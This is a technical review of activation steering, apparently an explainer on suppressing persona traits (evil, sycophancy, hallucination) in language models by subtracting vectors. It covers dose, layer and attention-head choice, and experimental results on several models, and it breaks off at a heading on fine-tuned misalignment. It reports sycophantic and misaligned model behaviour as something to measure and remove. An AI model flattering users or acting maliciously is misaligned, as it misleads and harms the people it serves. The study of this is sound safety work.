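| Size of the dose | Cost of subtracting | Cost of adding | Quadratic estimate |
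|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.0118 | 0.0122 |
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.250 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 1.44 | 2.75 |

An increase of 0.0125 in loss raises perplexity by about 1.3%, and an increase of 0.327 raises it by about 39%. Multiplying c by five therefore makes the increase in loss about 26 times as large. Small values of c offer a favorable trade-off because the trait's probability initially falls in proportion to c, while the increase in loss grows only with c².

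At a dose of 0.2, adding and subtracting the vector degrade the model's predictions by nearly the same amount. At larger doses, subtracting degrades them more, because in this example it takes probability away from the most common token. If the trait token had a probability of 0.2 and its opposite 0.5, the values in the two columns would swap. Words that express malice are rare in most text, so subtracting may often do less damage than adding, but this would have to be measured on real models.

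Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily harms overall performance depends on the assumption of perfect training. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, any change makes them worse, so performance is best at c = 0. A real model's probabilities are not exactly right, and a small subtraction could in principle improve them, for example if fine-tuning had made the model flatter users more than people do in the text it is tested on.

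### Very large doses erase the prompt

In the simplified model, cross-entropy grows without limit as more of the persona vector is subtracted. In the three-token example, each further unit of c eventually adds 1.3 to the cross-entropy. Real transformers behave differently because they rescale activations, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a separate result for them.

Because the residual stream preserves the edit, the vector after the last layer is

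h − c·v + R(c)

where R(c) is everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers rescales its input, so its output can't grow beyond a fixed bound however large c becomes. Eventually c·v is much larger than both h and R(c). The model then rescales the final vector before turning it into token scores, which removes its length and leaves only its direction. That direction approaches the direction of −v, whatever the prompt was.

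The two activations from the first section, (6, 5) and (2, 1), show how quickly this happens. With v = (3, 4), subtracting 10·v gives (−24, −35) and (−28, −39). Rescaled to length 1, these become (−0.57, −0.82) and (−0.58, −0.81), both close to the limit of (−0.6, −0.8). The next stage of the model therefore receives almost the same input in both cases. As a result, the model's predictions become the same for every prompt, and the cross-entropy levels off at a high value.

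Losing an activation's original direction is serious because the direction contains much of the information. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the direction of an activation did almost as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance.

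The length of the activations still affects fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a concept while controlling their length separately. Making the activations somewhat longer than they were originally reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the concept's effect. Subtracting a vector changes both direction and length, and the simplified model can't be used to separate the two effects because it doesn't rescale activations.

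### Tests on real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models. The smallest was a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, and the others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The twelve concepts they used were evil, sycophancy, lying, depression, joy, apathy, humor, impoliteness, optimism, math, coding and medicine.

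They built their vectors differently from the persona pipeline. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts for each concept, prompted for a definition followed by first-person examples, as if the concept were speaking. They compared these with either 500 texts about the negated concept or 500 texts that the target model wrote from an empty prompt. The main experiments used the empty-prompt texts, so their evil vector points from miscellaneous text to evil text, whereas a persona vector for evil points from deliberately kind responses to evil ones.

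To test the predicted bump, Taimeskhanov and colleagues added vectors at strengths from 0 to 200 and tracked the eight tokens that were most likely at 200. They show the results for evil at layer 5 of the smallest GPT-2, layer 14 of Gemma 3 1B and layer 23 of Qwen 3 8B. The probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. The pattern also appeared when they built the vectors from only ten texts on each side, and when they steered only the last token of the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most likely words for evil included "murderous" and "terror", and those for sycophancy included "brilliant" and "admiring". When they steered early layers, the most likely tokens often had no connection to the concept.

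The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate at large strengths. It predicts that these will be the tokens with the most extreme M, but in real models this was generally true only when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the last layer. No further layers process the edited activation there, as in the simplified model.

The test of the S-curve used 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, or 384 texts per point. Gemma 3 12B then judged whether each text expressed the concept. Its instructions accepted a single related word as enough, even if the sentence made no sense. A text that repeated "murderous" fifty times would therefore count as evil, so the curves measure use of the concept's vocabulary more than any character trait.

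Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that the prediction held more often than not. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying and erratic in early layers, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token over a range of steering strengths, and the output degenerated.

The curve for evil in Gemma 3 1B broke the pattern in another way, by rising, dipping and rising again. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the early rise to texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly labelled as evil. When they added examples of sad or gloomy text that should not count as evil to the judge's prompt, most of the early rise disappeared. The explanation is plausible, but they changed the prompt after seeing the curve and show the comparison only for evil and joy in one model.

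The cross-entropy results were more consistent. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy formed a U-shaped curve around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths in both directions. MMLU accuracy fell as the strength of the added evil vector increased.

Persona suppression uses the negative side of these curves, where there is less evidence. At strengths down to −200, again, most of the tokens that came to dominate rose in probability and then fell, and none of them related to the steered concept. This fits the theory, but it also means that subtracting evil didn't fill the output with words for kindness. The concept curves cover strengths from −40 to 40, but few ordinary completions express evil, so the evil curve can't fall much at negative strengths. A stricter test would start with a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait, as the persona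 pipeline does.

### Shared words, whole responses and safe doses

The assumption that concepts don't share tokens suits some traits better than others. Evil has its own vocabulary, but a word like "kill" also appears in instructions for stopping a computer program. In the simplified model, subtraction lowers the score of "kill" by the same amount in both contexts. Later layers of a real transformer can treat the two cases differently, but the theory doesn't describe how.

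Sycophancy and hallucination are harder cases because no set of tokens separates either trait from its absence. "You're right" is sycophantic only when the user is wrong, and a made-up date uses the same digits as a real one. M(z) can therefore capture the vocabulary of flattery but not the habit of agreeing with false claims.

The theorems also cover only the next token after a fixed context, but a response is a long series of tokens. Each token changes the context for the next, which can reinforce or counteract the effect of the subtraction. A small change in every token's probabilities could leave a paragraph's content intact or change it substantially, and the average cross-entropy would not distinguish the two. The yes-or-no questions used by Bigelow and colleagues avoid this problem because each answer is a single token, which may be partly why their curves were so regular.

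The theory also doesn't give a safe steering strength. The increase in cross-entropy depends on the variance of M, which differs with the model, the layer, the vector and the text, so a researcher has to measure it. One measurement at a small strength is enough for a rough forecast. If c = 0.1 raises cross-entropy by 0.002, then c = 0.2 should raise it by about 0.008. But the theory doesn't predict the strength at which this forecast stops being accurate, or how large an increase a reader would notice. Taimeskhanov and colleagues still recommend searching for the strength by experiment, within a range that the theory helps to narrow.

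## Choosing the layer and the place within it

The researcher has to decide where to subtract as well as how much. The usual method is to try several layers:

1. Extract the persona vector at every layer.
2. Pick a coarse grid of layers, such as every fourth one.
3. Steer at one of these layers at a time, always with the same coefficient, and have the judge rate the responses.
4. Keep the layer where the trait score changed most.

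Izawa and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues searched every fourth layer, which would mean testing seven layers in a 28-layer model. At 200 responses per layer, such a search takes 1,400 responses for each trait. Testing all 28 layers at five coefficients each would take 28,000.

The table shows the resulting layers for the two smaller models and the layers Kelkar and colleagues used in two larger ones, where a layer near the middle is a common default.

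| Model | Trait | Layer | Layers in the model | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | All except hallucination | 20 | 28 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 16 | 28 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 16 | 32 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Sycophancy | 22 | 46 | 48% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Sycophancy | 32 | 64 | 50% |

Neighbouring layers often work too. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) turns steering vectors into permanent changes to a model's weights. For each trait, it changes the range of layers that had the strongest effect in the 2025 search. For evil, the range was layers 14 to 19 in Llama and 16 to 23 in Qwen. For hallucination, it was 13 to 29 in Llama and 12 to 21 in Qwen.

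Because these ranges are so wide, testing every fourth layer is unlikely to miss the effective region, although it can miss the best layer within it. Choosing the middle layer is less reliable. In Qwen2.5-7B, that is layer 14, which is outside the ranges for evil and for sycophancy (18 to 24).

### What the search can get wrong

Because activations grow longer with depth, a search with a fixed coefficient tests each layer at a different relative dose. Suppose the persona vector has a length of 6 at layer 12 and 12 at layer 24, while the activations have lengths of 40 and 160. A raw coefficient of 2 then gives a relative dose of 0.3 at layer 12 and 0.15 at layer 24. Layer 12 might score best only because it received twice the dose. With unit vectors and a coefficient of 12, the doses would be 0.3 and 0.075, an even less fair comparison.

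Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they steered Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoder features. They tried the same coefficients, up to 20, at every layer and counted the features that failed to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points. In the 9B model, 3% of the features failed at layer 20 and 46% failed at layer 36. In the 2B model, the failures rose from 12% at layer 20 to 27% at layer 22. The features that failed at layer 36 still lowered refusal rates substantially at a coefficient of −20, so they probably just needed a positive coefficient above 20.

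This evidence is indirect, because Khan and colleagues tested different features at each layer, none of them persona vectors. The problem may be smaller for raw persona vectors if they grow longer along with the activations. A raw coefficient of 1 also means the same thing at every layer.

The search can also pick a layer where the subtraction damages the text, because it measures only the trait. In this invented example, a researcher trying to suppress a trait tests two layers with a coefficient of 2, then tries a larger coefficient at layer 16.

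| Layer | Coefficient | Trait score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 8 | 55 |
| 16 | 2 | 20 | 88 |
| 16 | 3 | 9 | 83 |

The usual search would choose layer 12, where the trait score fell furthest, but subtracting at layer 16 can suppress the trait almost as well and still leave the text readable. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, three of the layers they used amplified traits strongly, but the loss of coherence depended on the layer.

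Another problem is that researchers often choose settings by adding the vector, then use the same settings to subtract it. Perin and colleagues did this in the activation-steering runs they compared with their own method. They used layer 16 of Llama and layer 20 of Qwen, and chose the coefficient that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at 70 or more. They then reversed the sign and tested subtraction on prompts that call for the trait.

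| Model and trait | Coefficient | Trait score before | Trait score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.8 | 95.4 | 58.7 |
| Llama, hallucination | 1.0 | 97.5 | 79.1 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 1.2 | 92.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen, evil | 1.0 | 69.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 2.0 | 79.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 2.0 | 64.7 | 10.9 |

Much of the trait remained in Llama, but the layer may not be the cause. Izawa and colleagues found that text breaks down at smaller coefficients when they add the vector than when they subtract it, so a coefficient tuned by adding may be too small for subtraction. The layer may have weakened the result for hallucination in Qwen, since Perin and colleagues used layer 20 and the earlier search had picked layer 16, but hallucination may also be harder to suppress.

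A better search would test the vector the way it will be used. The researcher would use prompts that elicit the trait, subtract the vector at each layer with several coefficients, and discard every setting that makes the text incoherent. They would then choose the layer that gives the lowest trait score among the remaining settings.

### Where the persona direction forms

Izawa and colleagues looked for where in the model the persona direction arises, which could narrow the search for where to steer before any steering is done. They extracted persona vectors at the usual place in the residual stream and also at the inputs and outputs of the attention and MLP parts of every layer. They then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

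The persona direction in the residual stream changed gradually in the early layers. It then turned sharply when the attention part of one layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) added its output, and stayed nearly constant up to the last layer. Before the turn, neighbouring attention and MLP parts wrote persona vectors that pointed in opposite directions, and after it their vectors were mostly at right angles.

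To check whether the turn was a general feature of how the model processes text, Izawa and colleagues averaged the activations from responses to 1,000 ordinary questions and made the same comparison between layers. With these questions, Llama showed no sharp turn at layer 14, but Qwen showed a weaker version of the persona pattern, so some of its turn may have little to do with personas.

They also added the persona vector at each layer's attention and MLP outputs, using a coefficient of 2.5 and prompts that call for the trait's absence. Adding it at the MLP outputs had little effect. In Llama, adding it at the attention output of layer 14 amplified the trait most. In Qwen, the strongest effect came from the attention output of layer 20 for every trait except hallucination, which was amplified most at layer 19.

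This experiment has the same weakness as the usual layer search. An attention part that writes a large share of the persona direction also has a long persona vector at its output, so a coefficient of 2.5 gives a larger push there. The results are good evidence that these layers write much of the persona direction into the residual stream, but weaker evidence that a push of a given size works best there.

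The layers chosen by the earlier search fit this account only partly. In Llama, the chosen layer is 16, shortly after the turn at layer 14, and in Qwen it is layer 20, where the turn occurs. For hallucination in Qwen, however, the chosen layer is 16, three layers before the attention output with the largest effect, so a vector can evidently control a trait before its direction has settled.

### Three attention heads

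Qwen2.5-7B has 28 attention heads per layer and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. The output of an attention part is the sum of what its heads write. The persona vector u at the attention output is therefore also a sum, u = u₁ + u₂ + …, with one term for each head. Izawa and colleagues gave each head a contribution score:

score of head i = uᵢ · u

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The scores of all the heads in a layer add up to the squared length of u, so each score shows that head's share. Suppose a layer has two heads, with outputs (4, 1) and (−1, −1). Then u is their sum, (3, 0), and the scores are 12 and −3, which add up to 9, the squared length of u. The second head's negative score means that its output reduces the total along the persona direction.

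In both models, three heads scored much higher than the rest: heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. The same three stood out for all the traits tested, except for hallucination in Qwen, where the top heads were 8, 9 and 11 in layer 19. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. A head could score highly just because its output vectors are long, so they repeated the analysis with cosine similarity, which ignores length, and found the same heads.

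An ablation experiment tested whether the model needs these heads to express a trait by setting their outputs to zero while the prompt called for the trait. In Qwen, silencing the high-scoring heads of layer 20, then those of layer 15, and then those of layer 19 sharply lowered the trait score, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Silencing the high-scoring heads of layers 24 and 18 instead, or random heads, had almost no effect. Since the test also needed heads from layers 15 and 19, the three heads in layer 20 are probably the largest source of the persona direction but not the only one.

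### Five places to subtract

Izawa and colleagues then compared five places, or sites, for the intervention within the chosen layer, each with a vector extracted at that site:

- **MLP residual:** the stream after the layer's MLP part, which is the usual site for persona vectors.
- **Attention residual:** the stream after the attention part and before the MLP part.
- **Attention output:** what the attention part writes, before it joins the stream.
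- **Three heads:** the outputs of the three high-scoring heads.
- **Heads and opposing heads:** the same three heads, plus those that write against the persona direction.

Four of these sites are more alike than they look. If m = h + attention(h) is the stream after the attention part, then subtracting c·u from the attention output gives

h + (attention(h) − c·u) = m − c·u

This is the same as subtracting c·u from the stream itself. It also holds for the heads, because their outputs add up, so a researcher could apply the head-level edit as an ordinary subtraction from the stream. All the sites except the MLP residual therefore edit the stream at the same point and differ only in the vector subtracted. The attention-residual vector contains everything that differs in the stream by then, including what earlier layers added, while the three-head vector contains only what those heads added.

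Izawa and colleagues argue that the residual stream mixes the persona with unrelated information, and that steering with a vector taken from it amplifies this noise and damages the text. A vector taken from only three attention heads should contain less of this noise.

To compare the sites, they steered with many coefficients, from 0.5 to 10 for the first three sites and from 0.5 to 14 for the two head-level ones. Each coefficient gives one trait score and one coherence score. They ignored results with a coherence score below 80 and summarised the rest as

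score = average of best(k) for k from 80 to K

Here best(k) is the best trait result the site achieved with a coherence of at least k. The upper limit K is the lowest of the five sites' highest coherence scores, so every site has a result over the whole range. Their printed formula is for amplifying a trait, where a high trait score is good. A higher summary score also means a better outcome in the suppression results, so they must have reversed the trait score there, presumably by subtracting it from 100.

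Suppose that three coefficients at one site give these invented results, and that K is 95.

| Trait score | 100 minus trait score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 95 |
| 30 | 70 | 90 |
| 10 | 90 | 82 |

For k between 80 and 82, the best result is 90. It is 70 between 82 and 90, and 40 between 90 and 95. The summary score is

(2 × 90 + 8 × 70 + 5 × 40) / 15 = 62.7

A fourth coefficient that removed the trait completely but reduced coherence to 60 would add nothing. The summary score does not measure how low the trait can go, since this site reached a trait score of 10. The score is useful because it compares sites by what they achieve at a given coherence, so it doesn't matter that the same coefficient has a different effect at each site.

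The next table gives the scores for suppression, where the prompt calls for the trait and the researcher subtracts the vector.

| Site | Qwen, evil | Qwen, sycophancy | Qwen, hallucination | Llama, evil | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP residual | 99.4 | 76.3 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.7 |
| Attention residual | 98.8 | 87.4 | 42.8 | 78.8 | 65.2 | 50.5 |
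| Attention output | 100.0 | 82.7 | 37.3 | 91.1 | 58.2 | 55.8 |
| Three heads | 100.0 | 91.4 | 73.1 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| Heads and opposing heads | 100.0 | 91.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 | 71.3 | 77.4 |

The three heads gave the best score in every column, tying with two other sites for evil in Qwen. The choice of site hardly mattered there, since all five scored at least 98.8, but it mattered a great deal in Llama. Izawa and colleagues had included the opposing heads in case they helped to keep the text coherent. Including them didn't help, and it lowered the score for evil in Llama from 99.9 to 13.2.

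The gap in Llama may overstate the disadvantage of the usual site. Izawa and colleagues ran the whole comparison at the layers where steering the attention output had worked best (layer 14 for Llama and layer 19 for hallucination in Qwen), whereas the earlier search had selected layer 16 for both. A fairer comparison would use the best layer for each site. For evil and sycophancy in Qwen, both methods select layer 20, and the three heads beat the MLP residual by only 0.6 and 15.1 points respectively.

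The ranking of the other sites is less certain. Izawa and colleagues also calculated the score from the lower edge of each trade-off curve. The three heads again came first for suppressing every trait in both models, but the attention residual's score for evil in Llama dropped from 78.8 to 54.2.

The comparison also shows that the best site for adding a persona vector may not be the best site for subtracting it. When Izawa and colleagues added the evil vector in Llama, the score was 41.4 at the attention residual and 29.4 at the three heads. For hallucination, the scores were 56.3 and 38.5. A researcher relying on these scores would have chosen the attention residual, but subtracting at the heads suppressed both traits more effectively.

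### Larger models

The head-level results are less clear in larger models. Izawa and colleagues examined two 48-layer models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The latter is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token.

In Gemma, the persona direction changed sharply at several layers, which differed by trait. Adding the vector to the attention output worked well at layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. Coherence stayed high even where the trait score peaked, so the choice among these layers seems to matter less in this model. In layer 24, heads 2, 7 and 8 had the largest effect on the trait.

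In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the persona vector's direction did not turn sharply between layers. The most effective attention layers were 27, 32 and 39, and the best one differed between traits. Heads 10 and 22 had large effects, but the contribution scores did not fully predict which heads would work. For a model like this, comparing directions between layers cannot replace a steering search.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to spread a function over more layers. That may be right, but the two larger models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so the tests can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. The tests only amplified traits, and the comparison of five sites covered only the two smaller models. It is therefore unknown whether steering a few heads would suppress a trait better than steering at the usual site in a 30B model.

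### Subtracting at several layers

If several layers write the persona direction, it seems natural to subtract the vector at each of them. The coefficients then need adjusting, because the residual stream carries each subtraction forward to the next layer.

Suppose the persona vectors at layers 20, 21 and 22 point the same way and have lengths of 10, 11 and 12. Subtracting each with c = 1 removes a total of 33 by layer 22, ignoring how the layers in between respond. This equals subtracting the layer 22 vector alone with c = 2.75. To remove only 12, the researcher could use c of about 0.36 at each layer, or subtract the full vector at layer 20 and then only the increase in length at each later layer, which is 1 at layer 21 and 1 at layer 22.

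The closest experimental evidence comes from Perin and colleagues, who edited the weight matrix through which attention writes to the stream, in several neighbouring layers at once, so that it writes less of the trait. For evil in Llama, editing layers 14 to 19 lowered the trait score from 95.4 to 0.5, while subtraction at layer 16 alone lowered it to 58.7. In Qwen, editing layers 16 to 23 lowered the score from 69.9 to 0.2, while subtraction at layer 20 lowered it to 12.8.

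These results don't isolate the benefit of using several layers, because the weight edit also affects the prompt's tokens and the size of its push varies with the input, whereas ordinary subtraction removes a fixed amount. In a separate test on Llama, Perin and colleagues applied both methods at layer 16 only, with a range of coefficients. When they amplified traits, the weight edit still gave a better trade-off between the trait score and MMLU accuracy than steering at either the attention output or the output of the whole layer, so the number of layers cannot explain all of its advantage. A direct test of using several layers would subtract the same total amount at one layer and across several, then compare the remaining trait and the coherence of the text.

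## How the trait falls as more is subtracted

How much subtraction can lower a trait depends on how strongly the model shows it beforehand. Ordinary chat models flatter their users to some extent but show almost no malice. A system prompt can make the same model malicious for one conversation, and further training can make it malicious without such a prompt. Researchers have tested subtraction in all three situations, where the starting levels of the trait differ widely.

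| Source of the trait | Trait | Measure | Level before subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Evil | Trait score | 0 |
| Ordinary training | Sycophancy | Trait score | 4 |
| Ordinary training | Hallucination | Trait score | 11 to 17 |
| Ordinary training | Sycophancy | Agreeing answers to two-option questions | 60% and 84% |
| System prompt | Evil, sycophancy, hallucination | Trait score | 65 to 98 |
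| Fine-tuning on examples of the trait | Sycophancy, hallucination | Trait score | 89 to 100 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful advice | General misalignment | Misaligned answers | 27% to 35% |

The 0-to-100 scores for ordinary training and for system prompts come from Perin and colleagues, and those for models fine-tuned on a trait from Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Kelkar and colleagues measured the agreeing answers. The last row comes from Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*

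### Sycophancy in two ordinary models

Kelkar and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 questions about philosophy. In each question the user states an opinion, and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, because Gemma had a 93% bias towards option A.

They recorded how often the model chose the agreeing answer and the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. Before steering, Gemma agreed 59.7% of the time with an average gap of 1.01, which means the agreeing answer was typically 2.7 times as probable as the other. Qwen agreed 84% of the time with a gap of 3.00, which made the agreeing answer about 20 times as probable.

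Kelkar and colleagues built the sycophancy vector from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions in two unrelated sets. They scaled it to lengths of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 on Gemma and 50, 100, 200 and 500 on Qwen, in both directions, and used a separate share of the questions to choose among them. The results below use a length of 2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen. The random rows are averages over ten vectors.

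| Vector | Gemma, change in gap | Gemma, change in rate (points) | Qwen, change in gap | Qwen, change in rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic, added | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate, added | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, subtracted | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −5.3 |
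| Random, added | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

The drop of 8.9 points on Gemma may be close to the largest possible. A model that always picked option A would agree with the user exactly half the time, since each question appears in both orders. A model that ignored the user and followed its own views would probably also agree about half the time. Subtraction took Gemma from 59.7% to 50.8%, so little measurable sycophancy remained. It took Qwen from 84% to about 63%, with a gap of about 1.03, which is roughly where Gemma started.

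Although the three role vectors were not built to target sycophancy, on average they achieved 68% of the targeted vector's reduction in the gap on Gemma and 98% on Qwen.

The gap and the rate can give different results, as they do for Judge on Qwen. Suppose the gap is 5 on one question and 0.5 on another. Lowering the 5 to 1 reduces the average gap by 2 without changing either answer. Lowering the 0.5 to −0.5 reduces the average by only 0.5 but changes that answer to the honest one. Judge evidently made Qwen less sure of many agreeing answers without changing most of them.

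Sycophancy fell as Kelkar and colleagues added more of the three role vectors, up to the lengths in the table. On Gemma, the effect of the role vectors first clearly differed from that of the random vectors at a length of 1,000, and the difference was largest at 2,000. Sycophancy fell more steeply on Qwen, and at a length of 500 some of its output became repetitive loops. The researchers tested four lengths in each direction, which is too few to show whether the curve has the S-shape that theory predicts.

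Subtracting the sycophancy vector did not seem to make Qwen contradict everything. On the test of eight true and eight false claims, Qwen answered all 16 correctly, as it did without steering and with the Skeptic or Judge vector added. With the Devil's Advocate vector added, it answered 13 correctly, and the saved text was not enough to judge the other three. This evidence is weak because a single AI model graded the responses, the grading was not blind to which vector was used, and most responses were graded on only their first 500 characters.

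Multiple-choice questions also don't capture some changes that users would notice. When Kelkar and colleagues added the Skeptic vector, Gemma told a user posing as the philosopher John Locke that it must "respectfully disagree", but it still chose the same one of the two answers.

### What random vectors say about the direction

On Gemma, the sycophancy vector narrowed the gap by 0.88, while random vectors of the same length narrowed it by 0.22 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The sycophancy vector's effect was about four standard deviations above the random average.

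On Qwen, the sycophancy vector, which was built from 2,000 labelled questions, narrowed the gap by 1.97. Random vectors narrowed it by 1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.83. The difference is about one standard deviation, so if the effects of random vectors follow a bell curve, roughly one in seven would do at least as well as the sycophancy vector. Kelkar and colleagues accept that part of the effect may come from Qwen's sensitivity to any change in its activations, and they did not test the difference for significance.

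A large change to the activations may make the model less certain of both answers, which would shrink the gap towards zero. This is more likely than the random vectors containing the sycophancy direction by accident, because in a space of several thousand dimensions a random vector is almost exactly at right angles to any particular direction. Qwen's starting gap was three times as large as Gemma's, so it could shrink by more. Random vectors removed 37% of the starting gap on Qwen and 22% on Gemma, while the sycophancy vector removed 66% and 87%.

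Qwen's rate of agreement supports this explanation. Subtracting random vectors lowered the rate by 5.3 points, about a quarter of the 20.9-point drop from subtracting the sycophancy vector, but had more than half of that vector's effect on the gap. Loss of confidence narrows the gap on every question but reverses an answer only where the gap was already small. The direction subtracted therefore seems to matter more for Qwen's answers than the gap suggests.

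Ten random vectors also give an imprecise average. Reversing a random vector gives another random vector, so adding and subtracting them should have the same average effect. On Qwen, the two averages were 0.76 and 1.10, which differ only by chance, and pooling them gives 0.93.

On Gemma, adding a vector for the wrong role, either Peacekeeper or Pacifist, at the same length of 2,000 changed the gap by no more than 0.10 in either direction. On Qwen, subtracting the Peacekeeper vector at 200 narrowed the gap by 0.71, slightly less than random vectors did on average. So vectors of equal length clearly differ in their effects on Gemma, while many directions lower sycophancy on Qwen.

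Random vectors also usually lowered sycophancy on OLMo-3, so comparing against random vectors at the same dose is especially important for this trait. Kelkar and colleagues did not test a persona vector from the 2025 pipeline, whose effect might be easier to distinguish from that of random vectors than theirs was.

### Raising the coefficient from 0 to 3

Tang and colleagues used the 2025 pipeline to extract persona vectors for sycophancy and hallucination from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They then subtracted each vector from the same model's activations, with coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. For the two smaller models, they used the layers that earlier work had chosen. For the 14B model, they scaled the 7B layers by depth, which gave layers 34 and 27 of 48, and did not check whether other layers worked better.

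Without subtraction, trait scores ranged from 4 to 34. At c = 3 they were below 6 for both traits in all three models. Coherence stayed above 89 in five of the six cases but dropped to 40 for hallucination in Llama.

Tang and colleagues report these results only for c = 0 and c = 3, so we don't know how the trait falls between those values. It could have vanished at c = 0.5 or lasted until c = 2.75. Each score also comes from a single run and has no confidence interval. Where a score started at 4, subtraction could lower it by at most 4 points.

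On ordinary prompts, c = 3 takes the activations far past neutral, into a range where the extraction procedure collected no responses. Coherence was still high, so most of these models could evidently write clear text there. It is less certain that the text was useful, because Tang and colleagues measured only the trait and coherence for this kind of steering. A model that declined every question it was unsure of could score well on both.

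Llama's coherence score of 40 when the hallucination vector is subtracted is odd. The judge's rubric counts hallucinations against a response, so removing them should, if anything, raise the score. The low score suggests that the text itself had become garbled, in which case the trait score may be low only because garbled sentences contain few recognisable inventions.

A smaller subtraction also made the text less coherent while most of the trait remained. When Perin and colleagues subtracted Llama's hallucination vector with c = 1, under prompts that called for hallucination, coherence fell from 91 to 80 and the trait score fell from 98 to 79.

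### Traits that a system prompt calls for

Prompted traits start high, so a fall is easier to observe. Perin and colleagues used one coefficient per trait in the suppression runs described in the previous section, so each trait has only a single point on its curve.

Trait scores vary widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. For hallucination in Qwen, the average after subtraction was 38.6, with a standard deviation of 28 across prompts. Perin and colleagues note that intermediate averages tend to go with a nearly two-peaked pattern, where some prompts reliably bring out the trait and others hardly do. An average of 39 may therefore mean that the subtraction suppressed hallucination on most prompts and barely affected it on the rest. The average can also fall smoothly as the coefficient increases even when the trait disappears abruptly on each prompt, if the coefficient at which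 this happens differs between prompts.

Perin and colleagues also subtracted two or three persona vectors together, each with the same coefficient as when it was subtracted alone. This increases the total change to the activations, so it gives some idea of what subtracting more would do. The trait scores below are for the trait named in the first column.

| Model and trait | Its own vector | With one other vector | With both others |
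|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 58.7 | 31.8 to 34.0 | 17.1 |
| Llama, hallucination | 79.1 | 60.6 to 74.1 | 56.2 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 53.7 | 35.7 to 46.2 | 28.3 |
| Qwen, evil | 12.8 | 5.0 to 9.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 38.6 | 20.3 to 35.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 10.9 | 4.2 to 8.8 | 3.3 |

Evil in Llama falls by more than two thirds when the hallucination and sycophancy vectors are also subtracted, although neither trait is obviously related to cruelty. The three vectors may overlap, since part of each could represent going along with an instruction to behave badly. Alternatively, any additional subtraction of that size might weaken the trait. Replacing the two added persona vectors with random vectors of the same size would distinguish between these explanations.

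Only hallucination in Qwen rose again, from 20.3 with the sycophancy vector to 29.2 with all three. By then coherence under the hallucination prompts had dropped to 48, so the text had probably degraded too far for the trait score to be very informative.

Perin and colleagues also measured all three traits after each weight edit, and the results again suggest an overlap between traits. In Qwen, the hallucination edit lowered evil from 69.9 to 0.02, slightly further than the evil edit did, and sycophancy from 64.7 to 6.6. The evil edit had a much weaker effect on hallucination, lowering it only from 79.9 to 69.8. The size of the edits may partly explain this difference, since the hallucination edit covered ten layers at a coefficient of 0.05 and the evil edit covered eight layers at 0.03.

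The trait score could therefore fall because the vector suppresses misbehaviour in general. That may be fine, or even useful, for someone who only wants the model to behave well, but it matters to anyone who wants to remove one trait and leave the rest of the model's character unchanged.

### Models fine-tuned into misalignment

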